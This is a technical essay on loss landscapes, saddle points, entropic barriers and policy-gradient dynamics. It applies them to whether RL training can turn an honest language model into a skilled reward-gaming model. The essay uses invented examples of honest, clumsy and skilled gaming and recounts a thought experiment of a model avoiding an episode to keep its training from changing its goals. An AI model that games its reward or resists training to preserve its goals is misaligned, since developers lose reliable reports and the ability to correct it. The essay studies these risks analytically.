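If a model with many weights stops at a high loss, the number of weights is some reason to suspect a saddle point or a plateau rather than a trap. That reason is weaker for a model that already does well, because downward directions on the random surface become scarce as the height falls, and the traps in Safran and Shamir's experiments had low loss. The honest model in the dispute about training gaming has already been trained a lot and earns a high reward, so the argument from dimension is weakest for models like it.

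Spare capacity is a better reason to expect a detour. If a network meets Nguyen's condition for connected low-loss sets, and a skilled gamer has no higher loss than the honest model, then some path joins the two without rising above the honest model's loss. Somewhere on that path is a half-skilled gamer that does at least as well as the honest model, so the strongest version of the blocking argument fails in such a network. For a model that doesn't meet the condition, having a billion weights doesn't show whether a detour exists.

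## When a detour exists, does gradient descent take it?

In a wide enough network, there is a path to a better solution along which the loss never rises. Gradient descent may still turn away from that path, or follow it too slowly to be of practical use. In the two-weight landscape, one saddle point caused most of the delay around the circle. A path through a real network's parameter space may pass many saddle points, and their delays can compound.

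### A chain of saddle points

Near a simple saddle point, the loss looks like x² − y². With a step size of ¼, each step of descent halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. If y starts at one millionth, it takes about 34 steps to reach 1. The delay grows only logarithmically as the starting distance from the line y = 0 shrinks, so one saddle point causes a very long delay only if descent starts extraordinarily close to that line.

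Earlier saddle points can push gradient descent so close to later ones that each takes longer to escape than the last. Suppose one more weight has to grow at each saddle point, and every weight that has not yet started to grow halves at every step. If the first saddle point takes 10 steps, the second weight is by then about a thousand times smaller and needs 17 steps to recover. The third has by then shrunk for 27 steps and needs 46. At this rate, it takes about 79,000 steps to pass ten saddle points and about 1.7 billion to pass twenty.

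Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a function on this principle. It has d weights, and its minima are mirror images of each other, so it has no bad minimum to get stuck in. The function is bounded, and the maximum rates at which its slope and curvature can change grow at most polynomially with d. Descent starts at a random point in the cube where every weight lies between −1 and 1, and uses a fixed step size small enough for the function's curvature. With probability one, it stays well away from every minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, showed that such delays can occur with only two weights.

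Random nudges keep the delays from compounding. In the example above, with a nudge of about a thousandth at each saddle point, escaping each one takes about 17 steps, however long the earlier escapes took, so escaping all twenty takes about 340. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved a general guarantee for this approach in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*. Their method runs ordinary gradient descent, but when the gradient is very small, it moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around them. Descent then continues for a while before another random move is allowed. This works because the points in the ball from which descent would stay stuck form a thin layer, and a random point is very unlikely to land in it.

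The guarantee requires that neither the gradient nor the curvature change too abruptly from one point to the next. Strictly speaking, this excludes ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Under these conditions, the method very probably reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero and no direction curves downwards by more than a small tolerance. Concluding that this point is close to a local minimum also requires assuming that every saddle point is strict, meaning that the loss curves clearly downwards in some direction. The bound grows slowly with the number of weights, as the fourth power of a logarithm, so going from a thousand weights to a million multiplies it by at most about 16.

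SGD is also noisy, but unlike the nudges in this method, its noise can be zero in the direction needed to escape, as it is for a dead ReLU unit.

### When the way down is almost flat

The strict-saddle condition matters for skills with several parts. If the extra reward from two parts is a·b, the point a = b = 0 is a strict saddle point. If the extra reward is a·b·c, because each of three parts is useless without the other two, the curvature at zero is zero in every direction, and the guarantee does not rule out stopping there. If all the parts start at 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, gradient ascent on the reward takes about 700 steps to bring two parts to 1, about 100,000 steps for three, and about 50 million for four, even though reward rises at every step in all three cases.

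In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplying them in pairs or small groups along the branches of a tree. They prove that if such a network can represent the right answers exactly, then every point that isn't already optimal has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises, so there are no traps. Yet these networks can represent tasks that gradient descent cannot learn in any reasonable time. One is parity, where the network has to report whether an unknown subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones.

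Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points can keep gradient descent from taking a detour. For parity with n inputs, they find one at a half-learned solution, where the loss falls no faster than about the (n/2)th power of the distance from the saddle. With 40 inputs, moving a tenth of a unit away lowers the loss by about 10⁻²⁰, which is far too little to guide training. Parity is a worst case, and they stress that networks learn most practical tasks well. But their result shows that the existence of a path along which the loss never rises doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

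### Why noisy training avoids narrow stretches

Noise helps descent leave saddle points, but it can also keep descent from following a low path. Take a straight valley whose floor runs along y, with walls that rise on both sides in the x direction:

V(x, y) = ½·g(y)·x²

Here g(y) is the steepness of the walls at y. On the floor, where x = 0, the loss is zero for every y, so plain gradient descent does not move along the valley. But noise keeps the weights slightly up one wall or the other, and at a fixed distance from the floor the loss is lower where the valley is wider. Each gradient descent step from there therefore moves the weights partly along the valley, towards the wider part.

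Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use this model to explain why SGD rarely wanders along the low paths between solutions. Let the noise have strength T, equal in all directions. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The force on y is

−∂V/∂y = −½·g′(y)·x²

If x moves much faster than y, it has time to settle into a normal distribution at each y, with an average squared distance of T/g(y) from the floor. Substituting this for x² gives the average force:

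−(T/2)·g′(y)/g(y)

This is the force that a slope in the loss would produce if the floor of the valley had height

V_eff(y) = (T/2)·ln g(y)

Di Carlo and colleagues give V_eff as T·ln g(y), apparently because they dropped the factor of ½ when they differentiated V. The long-run distribution of the weights confirms that it should be (T/2)·ln g(y). The density at (x, y) is proportional to exp(−g(y)·x²/2T), and integrating over x gives something proportional to 1/√g(y), which matches exp(−V_eff/T) only if V_eff includes the ½. The slip doubles the force but doesn't change its direction or affect their experiments.

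The effect can be very large because it multiplies across directions. Suppose 20 steep directions each become four times as curved along some stretch of a path. Each halves the chance of finding the weights there, so together they form an entropic barrier that reduces that chance by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. (With the formula as printed, the factor would be about a trillion.)

T cancels out of that factor of a million. In this model, more noise makes the weights drift back faster but doesn't change where they spend their time in the long run, as long as the loss is constant along the floor.

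Real SGD noise varies with direction and, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out, with where the weights are, so the long-run distribution does not follow from the loss in this simple way. This may well strengthen the force towards the wider part, because SGD's noise tends to be larger in steeper directions. If the noise strength in the x direction is proportional to g(y), the average of x² no longer shrinks as the walls get steeper, and the force is proportional to g′(y) rather than g′(y)/g(y).

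### Drifting back along a low path

To see whether real networks have such barriers, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They joined pairs of them with the elastic band method and measured the loss and curvature along each path. The loss dropped slightly just inside the ends and then stayed about level. The curvature rose steeply towards the interior and came down only near the two ends, whether they measured it in the most sharply curved direction or summed it over all directions. On the path where they estimated the curvature separately in more directions, it rose in all of them together.

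Next they started training from points inside one path. Ordinary SGD leaves the path, so they moved the network back to the nearest point on it after every 15 steps. Doing this after every step would remove the effect, since the noise needs several steps to carry the weights up the walls. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started further in took longer. The last part of the drift went uphill, because the loss was slightly higher at the end than just inside it.

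The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes it. It was also faster with Adam and with momentum, a method that carries part of each step into the next. The time a network took to drift back appeared to grow exponentially with batch size, whereas in the simple valley it would grow only in proportion to batch size. The uphill slope may account for some of the difference, because larger batches weaken the force driving the drift and the slope then cancels a larger share of it.

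Holding the network to the path makes the force measurable, but a network that is free to leave the path doesn't have to return to either end and might find a wider way across. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that many low paths connect any two solutions and that their search method favours some of them. But they found a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between networks that share their early training, where any bias should be different. They also suspect that the elastic band lowers the noise in its search, because each network in the chain is tied to its neighbours. If so, the search could settle into places too narrow for ordinary SGD and find paths that are narrower than necessary.

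An entropic barrier on one path doesn't prove that training is confined, just as a rise in loss along a straight line doesn't prove that there is a trap. To show that noise confines training to one region, one would have to show that every low-loss path out of it gets narrow. Even then, training could still escape, though Di Carlo and colleagues call crossing such a barrier statistically extremely unlikely.

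Some evidence suggests a related effect in language models. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes their training as a slow drift along a river at the bottom of a valley, with fast random motion between the walls exerting an entropic force on the drift. The paper reports that a simple model of this process agrees well with real training runs, but this result concerns progress down one valley, not movement between two solutions.

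### When is a run's region settled?

If networks seldom move between regions late in training, it matters when they enter one. To measure this, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the data in different random orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final networks. If it rose by less than two percentage points, they counted the outcome as settled by step k, because later noise no longer affected which linearly connected region the network ended up in.

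| Network | Data | Settled by | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies split at the start of training, every network except LeNet fell to the accuracy of random guessing somewhere on the line between them. Copies that split later have less time to move apart, which could have explained the whole pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning rate to its starting value at the split, trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run, and got results indistinguishable from the original ones.

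The table shows test error. On the training data, which SGD uses, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any splitting point tested. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the bump in curvature on these lines persisted at later splitting points than the bump in loss, so copies that split late enough to have no loss barrier between them could still have an entropic one.

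Before a run settles, even a very small change can lead it to a different solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all noise by training two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, then changed one copy slightly. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a large training-loss barrier between the final networks. The same changes had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. Matching the units of the two networks did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order.

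Some of these barriers probably have detours, since both copies are good solutions and other researchers have connected similar solutions by low-loss paths. But if changing one weight determines which solution a run reaches, the outcome is little evidence of which solution is better or easier to reach. It depends on where the run happened to be when its final region was determined.

Barriers can also appear when a pretrained model is fine-tuned. Kwok and colleagues found that networks were usually much more stable at the start of fine-tuning than at a random start, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. On two of the language tasks used to fine-tune BERT, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with billions of parameters, on maths problems. Early changes during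 fine-tuning still mattered more than late ones.

The amount of noise also affects when a run settles into a valley. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained small networks on handwritten digits. At many points along each run, they switched the noise off by using all the data at every step, so the network descended within the valley it was in. They compared the valleys by which test images the resulting networks got wrong. Networks that branched off early made different mistakes from each other, while those that branched off after a certain point made nearly the same ones. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which add noise, delayed that point, and noisier runs tended to end in flatter valleys.

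Noise early in training lets a run move between valleys, and later it helps keep the run in a wide one. In the simplified model Yang and colleagues use to explain this, the barriers between valleys grow during training, while the valleys flatten and the noise, which depends on steepness, fades.

### Crossing a low barrier

Noise can carry the weights over a barrier in the loss, so training doesn't always need a detour. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trapped a linear network with 170 weights, using a task with two features to learn. Strong weight decay first made the network drop one feature. When they then reduced the weight decay, a solution with both features became better, but a barrier separated the network from it. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from a random start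 but took about 5,500 from the trap, making almost no progress until it suddenly escaped.

They repeated the escape at several learning rates and found that the logarithm of the waiting time rose in a nearly straight line with batch size divided by learning rate, which is the exponential law for descent with steady noise. But the slope implied a barrier of about 0.15, while the lowest path out of the trap rises by only about 0.003.

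Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to an entropic barrier from the many directions at right angles to the path. That explanation doesn't fit the simple valley, where narrow walls multiply the waiting time by a factor that does not depend on T. This would shift the line up without making it steeper. The gap might instead come from noise that changes with position, or from the conversion of batch size and learning rate to a noise level, since the theory they cite gives the noise level only up to a constant factor.

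The barrier height on the lowest path predicted the waiting time poorly, even in a network where it could be calculated exactly. There is also reason to doubt the exponential law itself. For squared error, SGD's noise shrinks along with the loss, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the escape rate then depends on the difference between the logarithms of the loss at the barrier and at the bottom of the trap. Climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 is then about as hard as climbing from 1 to 2, so a network that fits its data almost perfectly can be stuck behind a barrier that looks negligible on a plot.

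Large steps can get the weights out of a trap without any noise. Across a valley with curvature g, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηg. If the curvature in some direction is above 2/η, the weights jump from wall to wall, landing farther out each time, until they leave the trap.

Gradient descent also can't follow a detour that is too narrow for its learning rate. The walls of the circular valley in the two-weight landscape have a curvature of about 8, so descent can't stay in the valley and go round if the learning rate is above ¼. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which lets descent follow narrow paths but also makes jumps and noisy escapes rarer.

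### Equally good solutions and better ones

Most of these experiments compare solutions with similar losses, such as the copies in a splitting experiment or the two ends of an elastic band. The low-loss paths between such solutions are nearly flat, so even a weak entropic force can determine where training stays. A path to a better solution slopes downwards somewhere, and that slope may outweigh the entropic force.

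In the valley model, the two simply add. If the floor has its own height U(y), the weights behave as if the height were

U(y) + (T/2)·ln g(y)

The narrow stretch from before, with 20 directions that become four times as curved, is equivalent to a rise in loss of about 14T. If the loss falls by more than 14T on the way in, at a rate that keeps pace with the narrowing, there is no barrier and training passes through without being held up. If it falls by only 7T, the weights are still about a thousand times less likely to be at the narrowest point than at the start. T shrinks with the learning rate, so the same drop in loss can be too small early in training and large enough later. An entropic force can also overcome a slope in the loss, as it did when Di Carlo and colleagues' networks drifted uphill.

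Once a run has settled into a region, noise is unlikely to replace its solution with another that is equally good. The run can still improve, since a ResNet-20 has 97% of its training left when its region is settled. If developers change the data or the reward, the loss may start to slope where it was flat, and the splitting experiments don't test what happens then.

The dispute about training gaming depends partly on how much more reward the gamer earns and where on the path the increase begins. If an honest model and a skilled gamer earn the same reward, training can move from one to the other only by chance, and a narrow stretch between them makes that less likely. If the gamer earns more and reward starts to rise at once, the slope may move the model through the narrow part. In reinforcement learning, this also requires the model to try the higher-reward behaviour often enough for training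 to reinforce it. But if reward stays level until the gaming is nearly skilled, as the loss did on the elastic band path in the 136-weight network, no slope opposes the entropic force where the path is narrowest.

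## What changes when the gradient comes from sampled behaviour?

In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer, and the gradient moves the model towards that answer even if the model would almost never have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the gradient can only come from rewards for behaviour the model happens to sample.

The standard method is the policy gradient. (A policy is a model's rule for choosing what to do, written as probabilities.) After many attempts at a task, training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If π(y) is the probability of attempt y, r(y) its reward and V the average reward, the gradient of V is the average over attempts of

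(r(y) − V)·∇log π(y)

Subtracting V doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always sum to 1, but it makes an estimate from a limited number of attempts less noisy.

In the simplest case, the model chooses among a few behaviours. Behaviour k has an adjustable score θₖ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: πₖ is exp(θₖ) divided by the sum of exp(θⱼ) over all behaviours. The expected gradient on θₖ, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive it, is then

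πₖ·(rₖ − V)

The factor πₖ appears because a behaviour that the model rarely tries rarely contributes to an update. Training therefore reinforces a very rare behaviour only very slightly, even if its reward would be high.

### Honest work, clumsy gaming and skilled gaming

Here is an invented case with three behaviours and an average reward of about 0.690:

| Behaviour | Reward | Probability | Expected gradient on its score |
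|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.98 | +0.0097 |
| Clumsy gaming | 0.2 | 0.0199 | −0.0098 |
| Skilled gaming | 1.0 | 0.0001 | +0.00003 |

If we list the behaviours in order of gaming skill, reward drops from 0.7 for honest work to 0.2 for clumsy gaming, then rises to 1.0 for skilled gaming. This drop is not a barrier for this model, because probability can move directly from honest work to skilled gaming without clumsy gaming becoming more common. Each percentage point that moves this way raises the average reward by 0.003.

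The obstacle is a plateau, where the gradient's push towards skilled gaming is about 300 times weaker than its push towards honest work. A batch of 1,000 attempts has only a 9.5% chance of including any skilled gaming, and batches without it contain no evidence that it is rewarded.

At first, skilled gaming becomes rarer. Its score rises, but the score of honest work rises much faster, because clumsy gaming pulls the average reward below 0.7 and so makes honest work better than average. Mei and colleagues show that, with three options, the probability of the best one can rise only once its ratio to the probability of the worst reaches a threshold. Here that threshold is about 0.83, and the ratio starts at 0.005.

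With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the probability of skilled gaming falls from one in 10,000 to about two in a million over the first 1.2 million steps. It then recovers and overtakes the probability of honest work after about 4.6 million steps. If clumsy gaming weren't an option, skilled gaming would overtake honest work after about 42,000 steps. The step counts depend on the step size, but their ratio hardly does. Clumsy gaming, the low-reward option, therefore delays the switch about 110-fold without creating a barrier.

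All this assumes that skilled gaming starts out likely enough to be sampled. A softmax gives every behaviour a probability above zero, but that probability may be so small that the behaviour never occurs in any run. The example also gives each behaviour its own score, whereas in a neural network all behaviours share the same weights. An update against clumsy gaming may therefore suppress skilled gaming as well, unless the skill can grow separately from the tendency to use it.

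### Are high-reward policies connected?

The earlier theorems on wide networks need convexity, so they don't directly cover average reward. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove a version for average reward in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with policies that have a separate probability for every action in every state (a situation in which the model has to act), and they assume that every policy eventually visits every state.

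Their proof uses the share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Average reward is a weighted sum of these shares, so blending the shares of two policies blends their rewards too. If μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s, the policy that produces the blend is

π(a|s) = [α·μ₁(s)·π₁(a|s) + (1−α)·μ₂(s)·π₂(a|s)] / [α·μ₁(s) + (1−α)·μ₂(s)]

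As α goes from 1 to 0, this gives a continuous path from the first policy to the second, and the reward along it never falls below the lower of the two policies' rewards.

The same weighted blend removes the valley in the earlier two-step task, where a mixture of honest work and gaming earned nothing. A model that starts honestly reaches a state that only the honest policy visits, so it finishes honestly, and reward rises steadily from 1 for the honest policy to 1.2 for the gaming one. This works only if the model can tell at the second step what it did at the first. Zeng and colleagues leave open what happens when a policy sees only part of its situation, but they mention a related control problem in which the good solutions are no longer connected under that condition.

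They extend the result to neural networks whose first layer has at least two units for every state and whose later layers get steadily narrower. Even the strongest version of the blocking argument fails in these networks, as it does under Nguyen's condition, if a skilled gamer earns at least as much reward as the honest model.

Real language models are far narrower than that. A language model's state is all the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is impractical when there are many states.

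Connected high-reward sets don't guarantee that training will succeed either. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a volcano-shaped reward, −(x² + y²)² + 4(x² + y²). The points above any given height form a disc or a ring, so they are connected, but the gradient is zero at the bottom of the crater. A small nudge is enough to escape the crater, though a plateau may take far longer to cross.

### How long can the plateau last?

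For a softmax choice among a few options, Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradients always lead to the best one eventually. After t steps, the remaining gap in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best option at any point in training. In the three-behaviour example, c is about two in a million, so the bound can't rule out that the model is still working honestly until about 800 billion steps. The switch comes after 4.6 million steps, so the bound is very loose here, but c is the right quantity for it to depend on.

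Small differences in the starting policy can greatly affect how long training takes. In one example, three options earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. When the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 steps to escape. The delay can be much longer in tasks with many states. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, describes tasks in which the softmax method takes exponential time or longer to make substantial progress.

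One common remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over more options. Mei and colleagues prove that it makes convergence much faster, though the resulting policy is no longer exactly the best one. In the three-behaviour example, a bonus of strength 0.1 makes the initial push towards skilled gaming about four times stronger, and the model ends up gaming skilfully about 95% of the time.

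This remedy seems to work less well for language models, which have vastly more outputs to spread probability over. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's outputs earn on that prompt. If nearly everything the model is likely to write earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when a much better answer exists. (The constant depends on the output's length and on how sensitive the network is to its weights.)

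Variation in reward is necessary for progress, but it doesn't ensure progress towards the best behaviour. In the three-behaviour example, σ starts at about 0.07, but nearly all the variance comes from clumsy gaming and only about 0.2% from skilled gaming, so the gradient mostly favours honest work. If clumsy gaming disappeared and skilled gaming stayed at one in 10,000, σ would be 0.003.

Razin and colleagues tested whether small variation is a problem in practice by fine-tuning two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no variation, and reinforcement learning improved the rewards on these prompts much less than on others.

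Unlucky sampling could have explained this, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with only a few possible answers, which let them calculate the exact gradient. They first trained classifiers to spread their probability over several labels, then rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² for reinforcement learning but only as ln(1/σ) for supervised training. When σ is 0.001, 1/σ² is a million and ln(1/σ) is about seven, ignoring constants.

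On one of the three problem datasets, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and entropy regularisation did not improve on this. A supervised phase beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. Running only 40% of the usual supervised steps, on 1% of the prompts, gave 96% of the reward reached with the full phase.

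A model could cross the plateau to training gaming in the same way. If even a few supervised examples happen to show skilled gaming, the model's initial probability of skilled gaming may be high enough for reinforcement learning to increase it further.

Many current methods compare a small group of attempts at the same task and divide the differences in reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If one attempt uses skilled gaming and the other seven are honest, the update strongly reinforces the gaming, even though its reward is only 0.3 higher. But if skilled gaming has a probability of one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight will include it.

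### Rewards that training never finds

In an online debate about whether reinforcement learning produces models that pursue reward, one participant imagined that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, could trigger a glitch worth a million points of reward by taking 300 precise actions in a row. Triggering the glitch would be by far the best strategy, but training updates the program using only games it has played.

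If the program got each action right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion games. At 99% it would do so about once in 20, so most of the difficulty lies in getting the separate actions right. If the first 100 actions earned nothing by themselves, the gradient would not reinforce them. If they made the program lose more games, training would make them rarer.

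The participant added that the program may settle on strategies that already work so quickly that it never finds the glitch, however long training lasts. That doesn't happen in the three-behaviour example, because the probability of skilled gaming falls slowly enough that the program keeps sampling it. But it could happen in a real run with noisy updates and a limited budget.

Another participant thought that a model could usually discover gaming without such luck. Unless the reward signal is perfect, the answer developers want and the answer that scores best will sometimes differ in ordinary episodes. This argument is persuasive for simple gaming, such as flattering a reviewer, which a model might well produce by chance, but less so for gaming that requires many correct steps before it increases the reward.

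A model that understands its training could also deliberately keep a behaviour out of the data. The first participant imagined a model that had earned rewards for collecting raspberries and could now earn 100 times as much for a blueberry at the end of a maze. If the model foresees that getting the blueberry would change its goals, it can refuse to enter the maze, so no gradient towards blueberries arises. An honest model might stay honest in the same way. A third participant doubted that a model able to predict such a change would ignore the larger reward, and expected that EfficientZero, an existing planning program, would go for the blueberry.

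### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or amplify them?

A behaviour can be too rare for reinforcement learning to make it common. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mainly makes them use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.5%, but its pass@256 is about 72%.

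In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues also did a training run of their own, in which the success rate with one attempt per training problem rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

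With enough attempts, a base model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which could inflate these figures. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did increase the number of problems solved at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning amplifies what the base model can already do, and left open whether more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment would change this.

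The three-behaviour example shows how the average can improve while the range of behaviour narrows. In its first phase, the average reward rises towards 0.7 while the chance of seeing skilled gaming in 10,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 2%.

The main reply came from the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes its recipe as more training steps, a wide range of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model, an earlier version that training is meant to stay close to. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL's model with its base and reports both gains and losses in the range of problems solved. On a hard version of a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's model succeeded on 96% of first attempts and the base model on 12%, but the base model solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, which looks like amplification of an existing ability.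 On graphs with 20 points, ProRL's model succeeded on 88% of first attempts and the base model on 0%, which looks more like a new ability.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that it does, using a model that writes formal specifications for computer programs. On a set of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. Its success rate with eight attempts was higher than the starting model's with 256.

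*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) studies 20 publicly released models, including a version of ProRL, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It splits each model's gain into finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions. When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing, and the base models closed most of that gap when they had a longer limit.

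The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. All 20 of Yang's comparisons start from models that already reasoned at length and had learned much of this through distillation, so further training may have had less to add. *AuXSpec* cites a finding that prolonged training expands abilities most where the starting model is weak. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it only sharpened what the model could already do. But a k of 32 is rather low for testing whether training adds abilities, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

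Even 256 failures in a row don't show that a base model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Yue and colleagues' training runs used 1,024 attempts per step, so 1,000 steps would produce about a million attempts. A behaviour that evaluations miss can still turn up often enough in training for the gradient to amplify it.

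Small changes to single tokens can also add up to what looks like a new ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model that scores 71.1% on a maths benchmark with a trained one that scores 84.4%, and finds that their preferred next tokens differ at only about 4% of positions, or about 20 positions in a 500-token answer. If success depended on all 20 and training raised the chance of a good choice at each from 70% to 98%, the chance of a correct answer would rise from less than one in 1,000 to about two in three. One can call this amplification, because the model could already make each choice, or a new ability, because it almost never made all of them.

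For the same reason, much of the recent work studies whether training can combine skills a model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, and that practice on solvable sub-tasks builds longer chains of reasoning that the base model didn't have. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles, and some whose solutions had shapes not seen in training.

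Other experiments found limits. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen supervised examples of two-part problems learned to solve three- to five-part problems through reinforcement learning. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on single maths skills mostly failed to carry over to problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

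The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved, but both sides can accept its account of the limits of this kind of training. The model makes no progress on a task if it never samples a correct answer, but it may develop new behaviour near the edge of what it can already do.

For training gaming, this makes the honest model's rare behaviour more important than its average behaviour. Developers could sample the model many times on tasks with a flawed grader and look for skilled gaming. If they found none in 100,000 attempts, they could be about 95% confident that the probability of such gaming on those tasks was below three in 100,000. But a million training attempts could still include up to 30 cases, and the probability may rise as the model learns other things.

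## Can a model become a training gamer without first gaming badly?

How well a model could game its training is separate from how often it does so, just as a person can be a good liar and hardly ever lie. If a model's skill at gaming grows while it still works honestly, it can become a skilled gamer without first gaming clumsily. The blocking argument relies on every path from an honest model to a skilled gamer passing through clumsy gaming, so it would not apply to such a model.

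### Skill and tendency

Let g be the share of episodes in which a model tries to earn reward by gaming instead of by honest work, and let s be its skill at gaming, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7, completely unskilled gaming 0.2 and perfectly skilled gaming 1.0. (The numbers are invented.) The average reward is then

J = 0.7(1 − g) + g(0.2 + 0.8s)

The honest model starts at g = 0 and s = 0, and the skilled gamer is at g = 1 and s = 1. The reward valley between them depends on the order in which g and s rise:

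| Order | Lowest reward on the path | Depth of the valley |
|---|---|---|
| g first, then s | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 0.622 | 0.078 |
| s first, then g | 0.7 | 0 |

If g and s rise together, with both equal to x, the reward is 0.7 − 0.5x + 0.8x². It is lowest at x ≈ 0.31 and returns to 0.7 at x = 0.625. If s rises first while g stays at 0, the reward stays at 0.7 because the model isn't using its new skill. Once s is above 0.625, gaming earns more than honest work, so raising g increases the reward. The reward never falls along this path, so the lowest barrier across all paths is zero.

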